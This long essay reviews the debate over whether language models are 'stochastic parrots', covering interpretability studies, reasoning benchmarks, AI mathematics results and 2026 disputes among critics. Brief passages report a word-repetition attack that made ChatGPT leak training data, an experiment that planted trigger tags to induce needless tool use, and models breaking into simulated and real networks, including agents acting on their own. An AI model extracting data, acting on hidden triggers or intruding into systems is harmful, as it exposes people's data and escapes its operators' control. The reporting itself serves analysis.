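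While the model was partway through writing a program, a probe could predict from the model's numbers where the robot would be by that point, which way it would be facing and whether there would be an obstacle in front of it. The best probe's average accuracy was about 82%. But the model might have held only a record of the commands, from which the probe itself calculated the robot's state. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the effects of the commands and trained new probes to predict the robot's state under the altered rules. A record of the commands would have been equally useful under either set of rules, but the new probes did worse, so the model's numbers seem to reflect what the commands actually do.

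Bender and Koller could reply that the before-and-after grids are like unit tests, which they had counted as a kind of grounding. But the model received the grids as ordinary tokens and learned from them only by predicting text.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The 2021 paper said that language models stitch words together "haphazardly". If that means they don't plan, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear counterexample in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it chose the rhyme, they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Features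 for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words in the middle to suit. They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. One line that had been about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

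Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose to publish successes, and Anthropic has an interest in impressive results. These limitations would matter a lot if they had claimed that the model always plans, but one good case is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan, and this one includes a direct test of cause and effect.

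Their other examples are more mixed. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". Replacing the features for Texas with those for California made it answer "Sacramento". But a direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92, separately worked out that it ended in 5, and combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The model did calculate the sum, but its explanation looks like an imitation of how people explain addition.

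### Shortcuts and reworded problems

The parrots paper had good evidence that BERT passed some tests by picking up on accidental clues. Newer models also take shortcuts. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, took school arithmetic problems and added a sentence that did not affect the correct answer. In a problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days, the added detail was that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. A model that makes this mistake has probably learned to use every number in such problems.

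Two years later, rewording problems still lowered models' accuracy, but much less for some models than for others. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as scrambling the syntax. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8% and Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored zero on some of the altered versions. Most of these changes are harsher than adding an irrelevant sentence, so the figures don't show whether such a sentence would still mislead these models. They do show that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still depend heavily on how a problem is presented. Researchers were also still trying to explain why irrelevant sentences caused errors, and *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) looks for the parts of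 a model that fail when a problem contains one.

Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent shortcuts either. For *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an agent that could search the web or run code, and attached a meaningless tag to some of the factual questions in its training. When the tag later appeared on arithmetic problems, needless searches rose by 39 points. A similar tag on the mathematics problems, meant to trigger needless use of code, had almost no effect. The researchers planted these tags, so the result shows how an agent can go wrong but not how often this happens.

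### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence against reasoning in language models came from Apple in June 2025. The researchers included Samy Bengio, Gebru's former manager at Google. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023.

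In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle got large enough. Around that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without certain combinations being left together. Claude went wrong after about four moves in this puzzle, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles might be rare on the web.

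Critics took the paper by Shojaee and colleagues as proof that the models it tested were "mere stochastic parrots", according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025). Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI now seemed "truly remote". Shojaee and colleagues were more careful, and described their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning.

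The River Crossing result was seriously flawed because Apple included puzzles that have no solution and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Claude, noting that the puzzle is unsolvable with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

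Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi test is weaker. He argued that the models cut their answers short because the full list of moves was too long. But by his own estimate they had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate.

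The models could use the correct method but couldn't repeat it hundreds of times without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small error rate per step can look like a collapse on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, it will complete s steps with probability pˢ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an 8% chance of completing the 255 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. At 99.9%, the chance is 77%. On a simple task of looking up numbers and adding them, Claude 4 Sonnet could complete 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

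Checking each step helps even more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small model for each move in a separate call and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, and a lead of four about one in 100 million. However, people had divided the task into single moves beforehand.

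Voting over repeated attempts fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the method for a puzzle in which two rows of counters swap places by sliding and jumping. With 15 counters on each side, the model got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time, so adding votes did not correct them. Having it work out several moves ahead fixed most of these errors. Different models got stuck on different steps, which suggests that the errors came more from each model's quirks than from the puzzle. GPT-5.2 was run on a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have come out since, but long and exact work without tools was clearly still a weakness in early 2026.

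Gary Marcus conceded that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, but replied that we invented computers to do such things for us. That is a reasonable thing to want from a machine, but a model that can write a program to solve the puzzle can meet that demand.

### Text from memory

Language models sometimes repeat text from their training data, as the parrots paper warned. In 2023 researchers including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but had not memorised most of the other books they tested.

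Memorised answers can also make a model look better at reasoning than it is. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people had found the 2025 problems easier. The 2024 problems had been on the web for longer, so some of the answers may have been in the training data.

Developers still begin by training models to predict enormous amounts of text, so there is little reason to think that 2026 models have stopped memorising it, though filters may hide the memorisation. But memorisation can't explain how a model correctly summarises an email written that morning, or solves a problem that nobody had solved.

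### Contests, open problems and networks

Contest problems are new each year, so they are a fairly good test of whether models can go beyond what they have memorised. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 100%. But contest problems have known solutions and tend to reward familiar techniques, so open problems, which have no written answer, are a better test.

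On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, a high rate for open problems.

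*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong (December 2026), found that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians mention most had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which a computer can find by trying a great many cases, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Some of the AI work relies on older human ideas. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), recent records for elliptic curves, a type of equation important in number theory, came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

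The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into computer networks. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted any weaknesses, and both models had to do original security research to get in. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A real company might be harder to attack, because the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Even so, an attack like this requires a model to carry out a long series of steps, choosing each one based on how the network responded to the last. Many critics in 2023 said they had seen no sign of this ability in language models.

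### What a new proof could be stitched from

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the true number, 78,498. In one equivalent form, the hypothesis limits this error to at most √x · ln x / 8π for every number x above 2,657. The limit is about 550 when x is a million. A computer can check individual numbers but not all of them, so mathematicians needed a proof.

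Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments that accepts a step only if it follows from definitions and earlier steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n), which Lean accepts because of a rule of arithmetic it already has. Lean would reject 2mn as the sum, however convincing the surrounding text. Yates pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that experts still had to check that the theorem in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis. The next day, MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof.

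The parrots paper describes a language model as "stitching together" forms from its training data by probability. Claude can't have stitched together passages of an existing proof, because nobody had found one in 167 years. The data did contain definitions, known theorems and methods of proof, and Claude surely used many of them, as human mathematicians do. The difficulty is in choosing which of them to combine and finding whatever is missing.

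The probabilities in the description must then account for much of the model's success. Suppose that a proof had only 100 points where it could go wrong, with ten plausible continuations at each and only one that worked. There would be 10¹⁰⁰ routes, far more than any computer could try. It is fair to give Lean and Alpöge part of the credit, since Lean rejects bad steps early and Alpöge steered the search from a simpler problem towards one where two ideas might work together. But Lean doesn't suggest ideas, and Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial one late in the argument. A model that gives higher probability to steps that work than to the far more numerous steps that only look right has learned something about mathematics.

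The paper's more cautious claim was that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is still true in a sense, because a Lean proof consists entirely of symbols that a computer can check without knowing what a prime number is. But such tasks turned out to include the most famous open problem in mathematics, so anyone who took the claim to mean that the models would never do much was badly wrong.

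Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" after more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians usually want a proof to show them why a theorem is true, but for now they can learn from this one only that the theorem is true.

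### What follows for each claim

The capability claim is false. Language models do work that requires reasoning and knowledge, including some that no person had managed before. The narrower criticism that they are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict is still correct. A model that can prove a new theorem may still get an oddly formatted question wrong, and anyone who relies on one for medical or legal advice needs to know that.

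The 2021 paper's statement that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world" is also false if it means that language models contain no such model. Othello-GPT has a model of its board and uses it to choose moves. It is still an open question how accurate and complete a chatbot's model of the wider world is, and the answer probably varies a lot by subject.

The experiments don't settle whether a language model means anything by what it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a sentence when it picked "rabbit" before writing the line, but communicative intent, as Bender and Koller define it, also requires wanting to convey something to someone. Nobody tested for that or for consciousness. A system might be able to plan a rhyme or break into a network without being conscious, and we don't know how to tell from its performance whether it is.

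The claim about harms never depended on the models being incapable, and some harms get worse as the models improve. For example, a model that can take over a company's network for $168 would be much more useful to a hacker than one that could only guess likely words.

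## 2026: the paper's authors and fellow critics reconsider the phrase

Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, two of the parrots paper's four authors, each published an essay in 2026 about what they had meant by "stochastic parrot". Mitchell's, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, appeared in March, and Bender's in May. Both thought that readers had misunderstood the phrase, but they disagreed about where it stops applying, and neither account quite matches the 2021 paper.

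### Mitchell: the model but not the system

Mitchell still thinks that "stochastic parrot" describes a large language model, but not an "AI system", according to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that quotes and criticises her post. A chatbot or an agent combines a language model with other software, such as a search tool or a program that runs code the model writes. On the natural reading of her distinction, the phrase doesn't describe such a system as a whole, even if it describes the language model inside it.

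A reader's comment under the essay quotes one of the paper's authors, apparently Mitchell, on why the metaphor fits. She says a model learns by predicting text, so it "parrots" short spans that are likely to follow what came before. She adds that language models are "not designed for verbatim playback", so people who think the phrase means a model only recites its training data have misread it.

Mitchell also says that people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent, which she calls "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". The 2021 paper's introduction supports her, warning that people's tendency "to impute meaning where there is none" can mislead researchers as well as the public. The LessWrong essay nevertheless treats her explanation as a new justification.

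However, a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who decides that a man is French because he is wearing a beret has reasoned badly, but the man may still be French. Bender and her co-authors warned readers about a faulty inference, but they also wrote that the models did not understand language.

### Bender: a description and not a hypothesis

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender writes that she has followed the phrase on social media since the paper came out, at first because linguists rarely get to track a coinage from its beginning. One reader reports that she explicitly says the phrase is not an empirical hypothesis and that people have often misapplied it. If the phrase only describes how a language model produces text, a model's success at a task cannot refute it.

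The 2021 paper only partly supports the claim that the phrase was never a hypothesis. The words "without any reference to meaning" do follow from a definition. But Bender and colleagues also wrote that the models' lack of understanding "can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data", and cited experiments on BERT. Those results could be evidence for the phrase only if it was a hypothesis, which other experiments could then count against.

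Mitchell's distinction between models and AI systems would be awkward for Bender, who wrote in her 2026 encyclopedia article that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. In their 2025 book, as quoted in the LessWrong essay, she and Alex Hanna call language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". Mitchell co-wrote a 2025 paper that advised against building fully autonomous agents for safety reasons and, according to the same essay, credited the models with abilities far beyond parroting. Both women think people should not mistake a program for a person, but Mitchell also seems to worry about what the program might do.

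### What the 2021 wording covers

The paper defines a language model as a system "trained on string prediction tasks" and calls such systems "unsupervised", meaning they learn without people labelling the right answers. Kelsey Piper points out in The Argument that the phrase was coined to describe the models of 2021, which fit this definition. Current models have also gone through later stages of training, so they fall outside the definition even without a search tool. The paper's definition therefore supports a narrower use of the phrase than Mitchell's, since she still applies it to current language models.

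People use the phrase to make seven different claims, according to the LessWrong essay. The table compares the essay's verdict on each claim with the 2021 paper's position.

| Claim about language models | The essay's verdict | Support in the 2021 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They only record which tokens tend to follow which. | Refuted | Weak: the paper distinguishes them from older models that worked this way |
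| They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning. | Hard to defend, unless one defines reasoning to exclude them | Some, in the word "haphazardly" |
| Their skill is brittle and fails on unfamiliar problems. | Nearly refuted | Strong: the experiments on BERT |
| They cannot update their beliefs after training. | Refuted | Slight: a worry that models will keep outdated social views |
| They cannot answer for what they write. | Valid, but about social status and not ability | Strong: the footnote on accountability |
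| They have no goals of their own. | Refuted, if it is a factual claim | Some: the denial of communicative intent |
| They lack consciousness or a soul. | Impossible to refute | None |

The first claim, which is the closest to the autocomplete view, is wrong because training text can contain only a tiny fraction of the contexts a model could face. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and can take in 1,000 tokens at a time, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, a number with about 4,700 digits. A model can't look up what usually follows a context that has never occurred, so it has to generalise from the contexts in its training text. Older models avoided this problem by using only about five words of context. Bender and colleagues explain this difference themselves, and say that newer models can write text that seems coherent over several paragraphs.

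"Stochastic" doesn't imply that the models are crude, either. *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains the word with a hand of poker. Nobody can predict which two cards a player will get, but over many deals the results approach a known distribution, in which a pair of aces comes up on average once in 221 hands.

### Salvaggio's flock

In February, before either author's post appeared, the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) tried to extend the metaphor to agents in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. The essay opens, "AI technology is advancing." He wrote that agents could write code and keep rewriting it until it worked, and that critics could discuss what models should not do "without denying what they *can* do". Some critics, he noted in his newsletter, objected that even acknowledging such a change fed the hype.

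Salvaggio thinks criticism doesn't depend on the technology failing, and he uses two invented examples to explain why. In the first, a man has a model write a household budget program, which includes a fixed number that suits a single man. A single mother uses the same program and ends up paying overdraft fees. In the second, a small town generates software to schedule rubbish collection, then finds out that it has been sending residents' requests to a spreadsheet it deletes every night. Both examples are plausible, and in both the software has to work well enough for somebody to adopt it.

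He calls an agent system a "stochastic flock" because it stacks parrots whose outputs feed into one another. The image shows how one model's mistake can spread to the next, but it leaves out what makes agents more reliable than a lone model. An agent that runs its code and sees it crash gets information from the error message about what the code does. Models that received only each other's outputs would never get such a correction. Bender and Koller had allowed in 2020 that tests of this kind would give a learner "partial grounding", so by their own standard an agent system may have some grounding that a lone model lacks.

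In October, Salvaggio (2026) went through the paper's key passage sentence by sentence in *Stochastic Parrots: A Close Reading*. He gives the phrase a modest meaning, using it for systems that write fluent text "with no informed intention and operate without accountability". He accepts the paper's claim that models lack communicative intent, because a model has no message of its own and carries out the intentions of the company that built it.

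Salvaggio has more difficulty with the paper's other denials. The paper says that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world". He thinks one could say that a language model has a model of its own closed world, made of the ways people write. He argues that looking up live data about a train doesn't change this, because the train's position reaches the language model as more text. But a railway controller may also know where a train is only from text on a screen. If the controller's knowledge is about the train and the language model's isn't, the reason must be something other than how the information arrives, perhaps that the controller has seen trains.

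He finds it hardest to accept the paper's denial that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since companies use people's ratings to fit a model's answers to an imagined reader. The paper also claims that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and he notes the easy objection that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He replies that the data preserve only the surface of what those people wrote, not their intent, and compares the model to a dog that goes to church but can't be Catholic. Although he is sympathetic to the paper, his defence departs from much of the passage's literal meaning.

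Bender did not welcome Salvaggio's help. He recounts in *On Flocks* that he announced on Bluesky that he was "stepping back" from the parrot metaphor for agents. He had defended it to a room of people who designed agents, and concluded that many people stop listening once they hear the phrase. The title of Mitchell's post had also given him pause. Bender replied that the hostility to this metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed. She also asked him to examine the privilege that let him walk away from it. A week later she read his February essay and wrote that she had at first stopped at its opening sentence. She asked what he meant by "AI", how he measured "advancing", and whether he was saying that the models could do something the paper's authors said they could not.

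He answered that the models can produce text, code or images and sometimes give people what they ask for, and that the advance he meant was in "user experience". This undersells his own essay, because code that used to fail and now runs is an improvement in the software, however the user feels about it. Bender's question about measurement was reasonable, and by the end of 2026 there were good answers to it, including computer-checked mathematical proofs.

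### The charge of retreat

Opponents of the phrase say that its defenders claim language models can't do anything that requires thought, but when somebody objects, retreat to the more modest claim that nobody vouches for the text the models produce. Debaters call this tactic a "motte and bailey", after a type of castle in which people lived in an open courtyard and withdrew to a tower when attacked.

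In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges argues that the phrase fails on either a narrow or a broad reading. If it applies only to systems trained to predict text, it excludes every major model since about 2023, because none of them learned from text alone. Using it against them would be like proving that telegraphs can't carry video and concluding that television is impossible. If the phrase is meant to cover current models, it goes beyond the argument that supported it. Gyges adds that people have "never" used it narrowly.

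That last claim is wrong. The 2021 article in Science for the People repeated the paper's denial of meaning and also called the models' performance impressive. But the dilemma is real for anyone who applies the phrase to a chatbot in 2026 and relies on the 2020 argument. It is less of a problem for Mitchell, who narrowed the phrase openly, in the title of her post. People should be able to narrow a claim as the technology changes without others accusing them of a trick.

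The charge fits Bender better, though not completely. In 2020 she and Koller predicted that no pure language model would correctly complete "Three plus five equals". In a 2023 hospital lecture she asked when, "if ever", synthetic text was appropriate, and in 2025 she called the models souped-up autocomplete. A reader could fairly take these remarks as advice to expect little of the models. If the phrase makes no prediction, as was claimed in 2026, evidence can't count against it, but it also gives nobody a reason to think AI is unimportant. In her defence, the failed prediction came from a different paper than the phrase did, and she has consistently denied that language models understand language.

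Much of the apparent retreat may come from different people making different claims. The LessWrong essay calls the phrase's users a "conflationary alliance", the researcher Andrew Critch's term for people who share a word but mean different things by it. Some think that the models are simple, others that companies escape responsibility for them, and others that machines can't have goals. If an opponent refutes the first claim, people who hold the second may keep arguing, though nobody has changed position.

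Salvaggio counters that opponents attack a slogan and ignore the paper. He told an audience in Berkeley that its description "was not an indictment of what the system could do". The paper mostly supports him. Its introduction says that large models "have shown improvements on various tasks". A later passage lists options borrowed from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, including giving up on theoretical insight and treating language models as "just some convenient technology", which implies that they are useful.

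The authors did choose the title, though, and Bender later used the word "autocomplete" herself. Salvaggio admits that the opinion his opponents attack "is not from nowhere". He attributes it to lazy critics and anonymous Bluesky users, and says that serious scholars never based their arguments on the models being useless. But writers in The Nation and n+1 expressed versions of the same opinion. His opponents are attacking something people do believe, but they wrongly assume that refuting it refutes the paper.

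Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both dismissing the models with the parrot metaphor and revising the critique each time the models improve. They think the question is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and they want to use the metaphor precisely, to identify what people lose when they hand over mental work. This is a good question to ask about a chatbot in a classroom, but the answer depends partly on what the model can do. A program that can write a passing essay threatens a student's education more than one that can't, so a critique of what people lose still has to keep up with the models' abilities.

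### What people protest when they protest "AI"

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, November 2026) is about what people mean by "AI", a question Bender also put to Salvaggio. It starts from graffiti in Montréal and from protests where people carry pictures of killer robots and surveillance cameras, and figures for how much water chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the word "AI" hides which of these things people object to. It may refer to a method, a particular program, the data centres or an imagined future machine. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things called AI may have no common nature.

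Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this vagueness helps companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that the world would burn much more fossil fuel over the next few years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs most useful for climate research are mostly small and make predictions instead of writing text, whereas the new data centres mainly serve large language models. Someone who calls both "AI" can use the climate programs' benefits to excuse the language models' emissions.

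Luccioni and LaCroix make the same complaint about blame. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presents OpenAI's security failure as a quirk of its software. They are right that the company should answer for it, but people can hold it responsible and still accept that the agents acted on their own, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog decides to bite.

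Their larger claim is that protest against "AI" backfires. They call it a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage at a supposed threat to society's values, and say it makes AI look like a single powerful agent, which is how the companies want to sell it. That effect is plausible for posters of killer robots but less so for the most successful protests. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have halted the construction of data centres, and the people who demanded this knew what they wanted to stop. The label "moral panic" also fits badly because it implies that the fear far exceeds the harm, yet Luccioni and LaCroix call the anxieties behind the protests "genuine and justified".

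They also say that if "AI" names no single class of technologies, any policy meant to govern it must fail. But legislators can define a vague word in a law, as they do with "vehicle". Two of the paper's own examples show how this works: a Colorado law on automated hiring decisions and a British one on models that generate images of child abuse. The sensible part of the advice is to say which system one means. For example, a language model and a much smaller program can both help to detect breast cancer, but they use very different amounts of energy.

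Most of their remedies would fit the argument of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They want companies to disclose the labour and energy behind their products, and courts to apply ordinary law on negligence and consumer protection. A few courts have begun to do so. Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, and a German court held operators liable for their chatbots' false statements. Under the accountability test in the paper's footnote, such rulings could even help give a chatbot communicative intent.

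Another remedy is the watermark, which Bender and her co-authors suggested in 2021. Since August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers to mark the content their systems generate. OpenAI and Anthropic now do so, but they give their detection tools only to approved researchers and organisations such as regulators and the press. Ordinary readers still can't check whether a person wrote a message.

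## February to May 2026: the dispute over whether the left ignored AI

Before Mitchell and Bender published their explanations of "stochastic parrot", other writers had begun to argue about how the phrase had affected the left. Dan Kagan-Kans started the argument on 16 February 2026 with an essay in Transformer, an AI newsletter. Excitement about AI was already high that month. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had written a viral essay comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read attributes the comparison's appeal partly to paranoia about programmers' jobs and a short memory.

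Nate Silver, the election forecaster, had already made this complaint in January 2025, when he wrote that the left, unlike the technocratic centre, was failing to do its part in the debate over AI. Garrison Lovely had said much the same in Jacobin a year before Silver. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, Lovely says he was not reassured when left-wing friends told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence.

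### From a theory of meaning to a lost debate

Kagan-Kans opens with a post by Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Kagan-Kans agrees and blames a misunderstanding of Bender's claim that training on text alone "cannot in principle" teach a model meaning. He reads the claim as a philosophical position, because no improvement in the models could count against it. In his account, magazine writers and social media users encountered it third-hand and mistook it for a measurement of what the models can do.

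In his account, everything else follows from this mistake. If AI can do very little, something other than its usefulness must explain the trillions of dollars going into it, and Bender and Hanna's explanation is that the industry is a con. If so, the left has nothing to prepare for and can wait for the bubble to burst. That leaves decisions about AI to the people who expect it to change the world, many of them on the right.

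The confusion he describes is real, but the academics had encouraged it. Bender and Koller made a prediction about simple sums that proved wrong, and Bender and Hanna described language models as souped-up autocomplete.

Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete view to climate denial. Carbon dioxide warms the planet because its molecules absorb infrared radiation, which those of nitrogen and oxygen don't, but its 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds far too small to matter. Likewise, "AI just predicts the next token" sounds trivial because it leaves out what it takes to predict the next token well. In both cases, he says, people take a description of a mechanism as proof that it can't matter much. He also notes that the articles he quotes often depend on the words "just", "simply" and "only".

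The comparison identifies a real error in reasoning, but it is unfair in two ways. Climate scientists had decades of measurements and broadly agreed, while AI researchers in early 2026 still disagreed about how far and how fast the technology would advance. Oil companies also profited from climate denial, whereas the people Kagan-Kans criticises are attacking the industry that sells AI. The first difference has shrunk since he wrote, because it is now much harder to deny what the models can do. People still disagree in good faith about the models' effect on the economy.

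He makes large exceptions. He says The New Yorker, New York magazine and the New York Times are willing to consider a range of views. The Biden administration took AI seriously in its last years, and Bernie Sanders was warning about it loudly. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress on AI regulation, told him that politicians are more alert because they meet the public, and that the people who approach Bores are worried about what AI can do.

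Later events support the contrast between politicians and intellectuals. Sanders, the most famous socialist in American politics, was worried about powerful AI, and some left-wing critics thought his fears were misplaced. In the spring, *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, a post on the left-wing legal blog LPE Project, criticised him for fearing both mass unemployment and extinction. It fairly objected that his figure of 97 million jobs at risk came from ChatGPT, which his staff had asked to go through job descriptions. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026), two of the left's best-known AI critics, described his interest in existential risk as a "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast.

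Kagan-Kans claims in his headline that "the left" is missing out on AI, but these exceptions narrow that claim. Without the politicians, the general-interest press and the constituents who talk to Bores, he is describing some magazines, academics, podcasters and social media users. The claim is still worth making because these people influence what activists and future politicians think.

### What it might cost

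The first harm Kagan-Kans predicts is that the left will lose influence. Achiam thinks whoever gets to a big problem first sets the rules for debating it. Kagan-Kans says the right already has people on both sides of the question, some who want to speed AI up and a wing around Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, that distrusts the technology industry.

The second is practical. Matt Bruenig, the left-wing policy writer, worried that the left would refuse to use AI in campaigns while the right used it freely. According to American Association of Political Consultants figures that Kagan-Kans cites, 44% of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This is the only statistic in the essay that directly compares the two parties' behaviour, but it doesn't show that the autocomplete view caused the gap. A Democratic consultant may think AI works very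 well but avoid it because she or her clients object to it.

Lastly, the autocomplete view could harm policy even if few people hold it, because nobody would put much effort into the following plans without expecting AI to be powerful. Dean Ball, who until recently wrote AI policy at the White House, told Kagan-Kans that the left needs an effective state and should be asking how AI could help it deliver public services. Bores wants to use the companies' money to modernise the electric grid, because they now often buy power from old coal and oil plants when connecting a renewable source takes too long. Kagan-Kans adds that hardly anyone on the left is working out what form a universal basic income should take if people need one, or whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence.

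### How good the evidence is

Most of Kagan-Kans's evidence is quotations from four magazines, a speech by Cory Doctorow, a few social media posts and a joke by Will Menaker of the podcast Chapo Trap House. Menaker had answered a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel first. Kagan-Kans says the magazines "have converged" on the autocomplete view but doesn't say how many articles he read or how he chose them. The four magazines don't include Jacobin, although it had put the risk of extinction on its cover two years earlier. Recording the claims in every article about AI from a fixed list of left-wing magazines over a year would show which views the magazines published, but nobody on either side of the dispute did this.

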